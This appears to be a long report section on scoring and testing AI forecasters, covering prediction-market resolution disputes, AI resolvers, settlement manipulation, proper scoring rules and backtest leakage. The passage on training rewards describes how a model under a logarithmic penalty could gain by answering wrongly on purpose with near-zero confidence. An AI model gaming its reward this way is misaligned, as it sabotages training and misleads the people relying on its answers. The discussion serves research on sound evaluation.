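Earlier that month the same process had been used to decide a much simpler event. Traders had bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any of its more than 800,000 bitcoins by 31 May. According to Galaxy, the answer would be "yes" under the rules if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline, and the main sources for deciding this were information from the company and blockchain data.

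On 1 June Strategy filed a notice that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. The price of "yes" rose from about 10 cents to about 80. Polymarket then posted "additional context" on the contract, stating that confirmation also had to come within the period, and the price fell below one cent. Traders challenged two proposals to settle the contract as "no", but the final review also settled it as "no". Contracts in the same series with later deadlines settled as "yes" without a dispute.

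Galaxy concludes that Polymarket told people who had predicted correctly that they were wrong. Galaxy held "yes" shares, which is a reason to discount its criticism, but the sale dates come from Strategy's own filing. Galaxy also reports that UMA's voters have never overturned one of Polymarket's clarifications, although these are officially only guidance. If so, Polymarket's staff effectively decided the outcome after people had placed their bets. Two traders sued in July for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports an allegation in a lawsuit that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes can be manipulated.

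The two rulings are hard to reconcile. The Iran contract settled "yes" on a deal that Trump signed two days after the deadline, while the Strategy contract settled "no" on a sale that was completed before its deadline. People disagreed about whether the Iran deal had happened, but the Strategy sale was clear by the time of the ruling, and the argument was about when the proof had to exist. Galaxy proposes that every question specify from the start whether the date of the event or the date of its confirmation counts, and that nobody change this later. The hospital's two late-December strokes raise the same issue, since "the register will list" can be read either way.

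A scoring scheme that uses such rulings will score forecasters wrongly. Someone who had given the sale an 80% chance would have received a poor score despite predicting it well. Polymarket may be changing how it decides outcomes. Smith (2026) reports in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* that in October the company was testing a rebuilt system with modular oracles (an oracle is the mechanism that supplies the outcome).

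### AI systems as resolvers

The expert FutureSearch hired took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, so all 1,499 of the company's questions would have taken about eight working weeks. FutureSearch instead used three AI agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions, to search the web and answer each question. The agents disagreed on 131 questions, which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 then decided. Newer models now perform better than both of these models.

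Bosse and colleagues compared the system's rulings with the expert's on the 100 hand-checked questions and found four errors. Two were plain mistakes, one in each direction. In the other two, the system ruled on questions it should have annulled. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

The expert's three annulments suggest that nearly 60 questions in the full set should have been annulled, but the system annulled only five, all of them by Opus. Gemini alone would have annulled none, because it tended to accept snippets from a search page without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Opus saw only the questions on which the Gemini copies disagreed, so it could not catch a bad source that all three copies had accepted.

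About 8% of questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, are annulled, compared with an estimated 4% of FutureSearch's. The lower rate may be a sign of quality, as FutureSearch believes, but its questions also all fell due within about three months, which gave sources little time to disappear.

Combining the answers of different models improved accuracy only slightly in one test, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Kota gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best single model matched Kalshi's ruling 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence matched it 83.4% of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases.

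Accuracy fell to about 76% when each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that others gave confidently. None of the three was a leading model in 2026, so current systems would probably score higher, but the drop is a reason not to treat agreement as proof. Accuracy also varied by subject, from about 93% on sports to 58% on questions about companies.

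Kota found that agreement is better used to decide which questions need a person. All three models gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and those answers were right almost 98% of the time. People would rule on the other questions.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five AI models on a harder set of 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model matched the final outcome 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA's process, so a model that repeated the voters' mistakes would also score well. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but the models may still have seen later pages.

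Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from the rules alone which questions would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from the way events unfold, such as late or conflicting reports, though the models may have been bad at spotting loose wording. One of the largest disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a "suit" when he appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and few question writers would have thought to define that word. The hospital group can therefore expect some disputes even with careful drafting.

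### How rulings distort a record

Even honest mistakes distort an adviser's record. If a resolver gets one ruling in twenty wrong at random, events to which a perfectly calibrated adviser gave a 95% chance will appear to happen only 90.5% of the time, making the adviser look overconfident. Mistakes that favour one side are worse, because a longer record does not average them out.

The adviser's maker is an obvious source of such mistakes, since it sells the adviser. Using the same model as forecaster and resolver can have a similar effect without any bad intent, because a forecaster that misreads a question in the same way as the resolver gets credit for the error. In FutureSearch's test, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with an average squared gap of 0.134 between its probabilities and the outcomes, against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Two wrong rulings in 100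 could shift an average by as much as 0.02, more than the 0.015 difference between the two models. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a resolver built on a different model would remove the doubt.

Annulling questions selectively can hide an adviser's failures even if every remaining question is judged correctly. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 events an 80% chance and only 70 happen. If its maker finds reasons to annul 12 of the 30 failures, then 70 of the remaining 88 events happened, or almost 80%. Annulling eight, which is no more than the usual rate on Metaculus, would raise the figure from 70% to 76%. Each annulment might look reasonable on its own, because something unexpected has usually happened when a forecast fails. Readers can check for this only if the record lists the annulled questions with their probabilities and the reasons for annulling them.

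Somebody can also change the outcome itself. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Traders who hold the contract can buy or sell bitcoin to push the price just before the window ends. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow there in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was much sharper when the contract was close to even, where a small push could decide it. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have moved the price for longer.

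The researchers then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-second trading. In ordinary windows, a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance of winning just before the end lost 1% of the time. In the selected windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. A forecaster who had correctly judged the odds assuming no manipulation would have looked badly overconfident in those cases.

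Dai and colleagues identify 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Together, the accounts made $8.2 million in these windows over two months, mostly at the expense of small traders. That total is less certain than the trading pattern, because the researchers chose the accounts by their profits and did not observe anyone's intentions. The best evidence came in August, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the result only a sixth as much, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. Fifteen-minute contracts had shown few of these signs even before the change.

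The hospital group could lower its stroke count by ordering fewer brain scans or sending borderline cases home with a milder diagnosis. The temptation is greatest when the count is close to 320, just as the bitcoin traders tried hardest to move the price when the contract was near even. Publishing the count, as well as whether it fell below the threshold, makes a small manipulation less useful.

### Criteria for the hospital's question

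The group should settle the criteria before the adviser gives its probabilities, because the likely number of strokes depends on what counts as one. The criteria below are one possible set, based on the long-standing clinical test of whether symptoms last more than 24 hours. A definition based on scans would catch more strokes in patients who recover quickly, but would make the count depend on how many scans the group's own doctors order.

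| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Adopted programme A | The group's board records its choice of A in its minutes by 31 December 2026. The question stays open if the group later drops A or patients stop taking the drugs. |
| Patients | The 10,000 people on the enrolment list on the day of that decision. Nobody joins or leaves the list afterwards. |
| Stroke | A sudden loss of brain function caused by a blocked or burst blood vessel, with symptoms that last more than 24 hours or end in death. |
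| Counting | Each patient counts once at most. The count includes strokes treated at any hospital in the country, but not strokes abroad. |
| Date | Symptoms begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031. |
| Source | The national stroke register as it stands on 30 June 2032. Later corrections do not change the ruling. |
| Annulment | Only if the board cancels A before any patient receives a drug, or if the register closes or stops recording what these rules need. |

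The first rule depends only on the board's decision, so the question still counts if the group later abandons A. If the group did so in the third year because too many patients were having strokes, a rule that required five years of treatment would annul the question, and a bad forecast would go uncounted. The rule on strokes abroad is crude, but the adviser knows it in advance and can allow for it.

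A statistician at the register applies the rules and publishes a provisional count by 31 July 2032. The group, the makers of both advisers and a patients' organisation then have 30 days to challenge individual cases in writing. Three neurologists with no ties to any of them, or to the programmes' suppliers, decide the challenges by majority vote for a fixed fee. The national neurological society appoints them in 2032, because anyone named now may have retired by then. They see the medical records, but not the forecasts, the programme or the running total. If a rule is unclear, they choose the reading closest to the adviser's original claim, which the group stored with the question, and explain their choice. They may not add conditions, and their decision is final.

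In the case that opened this section, the two December strokes count, because the symptoms began before the deadline and the register entered them before 30 June. The four patients who recovered within an hour do not count, if the neurologists confirm the recovery times from the records. The final figure is 316, and the prediction came true.

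## Scoring the predictions and counting how many are needed

The stroke prediction came true. The adviser had given it a 60% chance and its rival 5%. The group needs a scoring rule to measure how much better the adviser did.

The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is (q − y)², where q is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The adviser scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and the rival (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's own 1950 scale ran to 2 because he added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain".)

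The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The adviser scores −0.51 and the rival −3.00. A perfect score is again 0, but there is no lower limit. The gap of 2.48 between the advisers is the logarithm of 12, their likelihood ratio for this event. Adding log scores over many independent questions is therefore equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios.

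### Why an honest report scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The forecaster then expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². As Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows, this simplifies to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term does not depend on the reported probability q, and the second term is zero only if q = p. A forecaster who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.33 if they report 90%.

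Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster's expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p. The expected score is therefore highest when the forecaster honestly reports q = p. Both proofs assume that the report does not affect the event.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the score is the unsquared gap between q and y, the expected gap is p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes 60% expects a gap of 0.48 from reporting 60% but only 0.40 from reporting 100%. Counting the share of correct calls has a similar defect, because a correct call at 51% counts the same as one at 99%.

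Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index takes the square root of the average Brier score and converts it to a scale from 0 to 100, on which always forecasting 50% earns 50. They mistakenly called it strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, and Kučinskas and colleagues published a correction in March 2026. The rankings did not change, but a forecaster rewarded by the index on each question would have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

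The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 99.9% gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, so people who use the logarithmic rule often set a floor, for example by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the floor breaks the guarantee that honest reports get the best expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance can report 0% instead and get the same score if it happens and a slightly better one if it doesn't. This matters mainly for rare events. Wrong rulings have the opposite effect and reward reports that are less extreme than the forecaster's beliefs. If one ruling in twenty is wrong at random, a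 forecaster who is certain of an event should say 95%.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Suppose the group also obtains the adviser's record on 100 earlier questions about whether particular events would happen in health programmes, and that 40 of those events happened. The adviser used only three probabilities, and its average Brier score was 0.20.

| Probability given | Questions | Came true | Share true | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit |
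|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out this split in 1973. Each row's calibration penalty is the squared gap between the probability given and the share that came true, weighted by the row's share of the questions. For the bottom row of forecasts that is 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.009. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell cases apart. Each row's credit for it is the squared gap between the row's share true and the overall share, weighted the same way, which for the bottom row is 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.40)² = 0.025. (Murphy called this "resolution", which forecasting tournaments use for the ruling on a question.) The uncertainty in the events themselves is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which no forecaster can change. The Brier score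 is the uncertainty plus the penalties minus the credits, summed over all rows, or 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.20.

The group can repair poor calibration if the pattern lasts. It could read the adviser's 80% as 65% and its 10% as 15%, which would bring the score down to 0.19. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that the score under any proper scoring rule splits into a calibration penalty and a remainder, and that the remainder is the best score anyone could get while keeping the same groups of forecasts. Adjusting the percentages can't repair weak discrimination, because the adviser has given the same forecast to cases that will happen and cases that won't.

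With only forty forecasts, the share coming true would typically vary by about 6 points even if the adviser's 80% were right, so 65% probably reflects real overconfidence. The 15% in the top row is only about one standard deviation from 10% and could easily be luck.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that good discrimination can hide bad calibration. This matters to anyone who uses probabilities to weigh benefits against harms. A hospital group weighing 35 fewer strokes against 60 more falls needs both numbers to be right. But looking only at calibration is also a mistake. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual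 winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, so events given 10% happened 20% of the time, and the better-informed forecaster looks worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks this forecaster first, with 0.0085 against 0.0099.

The split also assumes repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that it is hard to apply to a mixture of topics, deadlines and updated forecasts. If most of the adviser's 80% forecasts were about blood pressure falling and most of its 10% forecasts were about suppliers going bankrupt, it would get discrimination credit for telling apart two kinds of event that the group could already tell apart.

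### Baselines and difficulty

An adviser that said 40% to all 100 questions would have scored 0.24. The *skill score* is the percentage by which the adviser's score is below that baseline, here 1 − 0.20/0.24, or about 17%. It depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, used a baseline of always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, so a superforecaster score of 0.081 gave a skill score of 68%. Part of that 68% comes from easy questions, on which hardly anybody would say 50%.

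Mixing easy and hard questions can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues take 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% to the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15. It averages about 0.10 and looks better, since lower scores are better.

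The fairest baseline is usually a forecast the client could have had for free, such as the trend in the hospital group's own stroke figures. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows many entrants the current market price. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an entrant that submitted that price as its forecast would score 70.93 on the Brier Index for these questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse.

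Forecasters are harder to compare when they answer different questions, because a mean Brier score depends on which events a person chose to forecast, as *An IRT forecasting model* notes. One remedy is to subtract the score that a crowd got on the same question, which *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does with the crowd's median forecast. Suppose one adviser gives 60% to an event that the market put at 50%, another gives 80% to an event that the market put at 90%, and both events happen. The advisers' raw scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which favours the second. Subtracting the market's scores of 0.25 and 0.01 gives −0.09 and 0.03, which favours the first.

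ForecastBench uses a version of this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes its adjusted score as the raw score minus an estimate of the question's difficulty, plus the average difficulty of all questions. For market questions, the difficulty is the market's own squared error. For questions built from data series, a statistical model estimates how much of each score is due to the question rather than the forecaster, using the many forecasters whose question sets partly overlap. Dominus reports that in the institute's test on simulated forecasters of known skill, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

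The adjustment cannot make up for missing data. The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions in July 2024 and share none with the newest models, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledge in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so any comparison between the two relies on a chain of older models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that this is extrapolation. The company sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

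Dominus also found that forecasters tend to come closest to the market on questions that are hard for the market too, so an adviser that answered mostly hard questions would score slightly better. For the superforecasters this effect was negligible. Their published index on market questions nevertheless fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions had become harder. An adjusted score is therefore comparable only with others from the same day.

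### How many predictions

Each question yields only one outcome, so detecting a wrong probability takes many questions, as Bosse and colleagues note. Suppose the adviser often says 60% for events that really happen 70% of the time. The group wants at most a 5% risk of faulting an adviser whose 60% is right, and an 80% chance of catching an error of this size.

If 60% is right, the share that comes true among n independent events has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/n), or 0.490/√n. The group will reject the 60% if the share lies more than 1.96 standard deviations away, which happens by chance 5% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, the standard deviation is 0.458/√n, and the share will be higher than a line 0.84 standard deviations below 70% in 80% of cases. The group needs the two lines to meet:

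0.60 + 1.96 × 0.490/√n = 0.70 − 0.84 × 0.458/√n

This gives √n ≈ 13.5 and n ≈ 181. The group would reject the adviser's 60% if more than about 67% of the events came true.

All 181 forecasts must be at 60%, so an adviser that uses the whole scale needs a much longer record to include that many. Detecting an error of 20 points would take only 42 such forecasts, and an error of 5 points about 740.

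Choosing between two advisers takes even more questions. If one says 70% and the other 60%, and 70% is right, the better adviser's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Detecting the average difference at the same standards takes roughly 660 questions. The number is larger because the two advisers would be equally accurate if the true rate were 65%, so the data have to rule out that rate as well.

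Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates contests between a forecaster who always knows the true probability and others whose forecasts contain random errors. A forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 points still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests.

Picking the winner from a large field is riskier. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, and a few of the many slightly worse ones outscored them because their errors happened to lean towards what occurred. When the whole field was less accurate, the best contestants won more often, though still less often than one might expect.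 The simulation assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which is unrealistic because real contestants read the same news. Even so, a group that asked 50 AI systems for advice and hired the top scorer should expect that system's later forecasts to be worse than its record.

These calculations all assume independent questions. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. If the disease spread, most answers would be "yes", so the 15 questions give less evidence of skill than 15 unrelated ones would. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within it. With groups of 15 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 3.8. A record of 180 such questions then counts as about 47 independent ones, and matching 181 independent questions would take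 almost 690. At that correlation, questions about one outbreak never count for more than five independent ones, however many are asked.

Nobody knows r in advance, so Metaculus proposes a rule of thumb that gives each of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Under this rule, 15 questions count as 3.75, close to the result for a correlation of 0.2. Even in a contest with more than 100 questions, applying the weights moved one forecasting bot from 13th place to 6th and another from 18th to 36th. The hospital group's own predictions about strokes, falls and blood pressure concern the same 10,000 patients, so even a large number of them will count as only a few independent predictions.

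### What good calibration does not prove

Even a very long record of perfect calibration may come from a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in a 1998 paper. Their forecaster gives a probability each day and then sees whether the event happened. In the long run its forecasts are almost certain to be calibrated, whatever sequence of events occurs, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the method.

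A later version by Foster shows how this works. The forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a tally for each. If events it gave 30% have happened more than 30% of the time, 30% has been too low. Since 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low, either some value on the grid is already about right, or there are two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the forecaster picks between the two at random, with odds set by the size of their past errors, and doesn't need to know what the event is. Whether or not the event then happens, the expected worsening of one tally roughly cancels the expected improvement in the other.

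Such a forecaster need not discriminate at all, so the Brier score may show it to be no better than the base rate. But Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem goes beyond calibration. If a test examines a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes, and almost always passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are, then someone with no knowledge can pass it just as reliably by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no fixed end, provided the verdict depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. There are tests that someone with no knowledge cannot pass, but they have to use predictions about situations that have not arisen yet. The hospital group could collect some such predictions by asking now what the adviser would say in 2029 if there had been 90 strokes by then, and what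 it would say if there had been 160.

A demanding scoring rule does not contradict Sandroni's result, because it does not meet his condition. A group that accepts only advisers who beat the base rate will reject one who correctly gives a 50% chance of heads on each of a series of fair coin tosses. That seems a minor loss, since nobody needs advice on coin tosses. Other theorists have taken a similar approach more formally, by limiting the theories a forecaster may claim to know, or by designing tests that take an impractical amount of computing to pass without knowledge. The computing barrier may offer less protection when the adviser is an AI system in a data centre.

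The other reply is to compare rival forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a likelihood-ratio test will usually pick that one, unless the other has been giving nearly the same forecasts, in which case it matters less whom the client believes. *On comparison of expert* (2017) allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", so the test can avoid ever picking the wrong forecaster, though it will sometimes pick neither. It reaches a correct verdict when the two forecasters' claims about the whole course of events are completely incompatible. This is a reason to retain the hospital's rival adviser after the decision.

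### Scores as training rewards

AI companies can also use a scoring rule to train a forecaster, by rewarding answers according to their score. Honest reporting earns the best expected reward under every proper rule. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters. They took GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to modify, and trained five copies on the same 7,076 questions drawn from the news, changing only the scoring rule. Each copy answered every question eight times, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

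Besides the Brier and logarithmic rules, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two rules from the "beta" family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. They then scored all the models on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% came true. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probabilities given and the shares of predictions that came true.

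| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Always predicting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Relative to that baseline, training with the best rules raised the skill score from about 9% to 19%. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it gives nearly the same reward for predicting 5% as for 20%, so telling unlikely events apart barely increased the model's reward.

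The Brier-trained model's lead in Brier score was only 0.0005. When the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic training three times each, the order flipped, with the Brier-trained models averaging 0.1662 and the log-trained models 0.1651. The kinds of error still differed. The researchers estimated that the Brier-trained models drew more real information from the evidence, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random scatter. A client who can average many forecasts might therefore prefer a Brier-trained model, and a hospital group that acts on a single figure might prefer a log-trained one. But the results cover one model and one set of questions, and most of the scoring rules had only one training run, so it would be rash to choose an adviser on this basis.

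The gap between proper and improper rewards is probably larger. Much current training gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this will make models overconfident. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers at MIT instead had the model state its confidence and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. They avoided the logarithmic penalty because a model could escape it by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting almost no confidence. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, tries, and honestly reports 50%, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 with the Brier penalty but 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 with the logarithmic one. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either, so the model does better by failing on purpose under the logarithmic penalty. This can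 happen even though the penalty is proper, because the model also chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting.

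## Testing an AI forecaster on future and past questions

The hospital group needs hundreds of resolved predictions to judge its adviser, and its own stroke question stays open until 2032. It can build a record sooner by asking the AI system about other events. Nobody can look up the answers to questions about future events, but the group has to wait for them. It can score predictions about past events the same afternoon, provided the system has no way of finding out what happened. A test on past events is called a *backtest*, and *leakage* is any information about the answer that reaches the system during one.

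### How answers leak

Paleka and colleagues found flaws in all three of the obvious precautions for testing a forecaster on past questions. These are to use questions asked before a chosen date, limit web searches to pages from before that date, and pick a model whose training data end even earlier.

The choice of questions for a backtest can give answers away, because only questions with known answers can be scored. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". A system that can tell when the test is taking place can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

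This happens in real test sets. Danny Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so early if the war had already started. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi's set and at least 10% of a later set. The hospital's question would have the same flaw. If "fewer than 320 strokes in five years" appeared as a resolved question in a backtest after three years, the count must already have reached 320. The fix is to keep only questions for which a resolver could have confirmed either answer by the test date.

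Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because news reports mostly cover events that happened. One set, by Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the set is too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, and even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. Companies that close also drop out of the news, so few people write questions about their revenue two quarters later, which would be zero.

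Web searches limited by date also leak later information. Site owners update old pages without changing the date, and an old page's sidebar may show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

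Search rankings can reveal later events even when every page in the results has the right date. Results for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the ranking reflected what people had searched for since then. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't fix this, and it can make the test too easy, since some of those pages would have misled a forecaster before their owners updated them. A simple keyword search of a fixed archive of dated pages is safer, though it finds less.

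A model may also have learned the answers to past questions in training, even if the events came after its published "knowledge cutoff". Developers publish this date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training data contain nothing newer. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When researchers asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it reported no record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the correct city. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't help much. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier score between models given such instructions and models that lacked the knowledge.

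A model's release date is the only firm limit on how recent its training data can be. In December 2026, a client backtesting a model released in September therefore has only about three months of events to ask about.

Leakage matters most when a claim rests on a small margin. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecaster after a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which it scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The system had scored 0.0999 before a statistical correction, which the team did not apply to the crowd. Halawi then found the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

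The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, has better evidence behind it. Several AI agents search for news and forecast separately, a supervising agent resolves their disagreements, and a final correction adjusts the probability. On two past rounds of ForecastBench it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had revealed the answers to just 3% of the questions, they would account for the whole lead (3% of 0.108 is about 0.003). In a live test on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, the system scored 0.100, but the developers acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

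Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out afterwards that leakage inflated a published result, though they have no proof that it inflated any. That uncertainty is a good reason for a buyer to give a supplier's backtest less weight than even a short live record.

### What waiting does not fix

Live questions have faults too. Many come from public platforms where people have already been forecasting for months. An AI system that finds the question's page can repeat the crowd's forecast, and comparing the system with the crowd then means very little. On Manifold, for example, users started betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

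A ranking can also reward gambling. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and every event in a set of questions has a 90% chance if the first party wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster that assumes the first party will win gives every event 90%, and scores 0.09 if it guessed right and 0.73 if it guessed wrong. The gambler does worse on average, at 0.41, but if ten of twenty entrants gamble and don't all pick the same party, a gambler comes first whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the ranking.

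The questions are also unevenly spread across subjects. In an early version of ForecastBench's question bank, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts. Only 297 concerned health or biology, and 215 of those came from Wikipedia. A hospital group that chose an AI adviser by overall rank would have been relying mainly on the adviser's ability to forecast armed conflict.

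### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is still the most informative public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. As Epoch AI notes, its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms, shown with prices that are ten days old when the forecasts are due. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from templates and sources such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict records. New entries join the main ranking after 50 days, so that enough of their questions have resolved.

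The human side of the comparison is the median forecast of the 39 superforecasters who took part in 2024.

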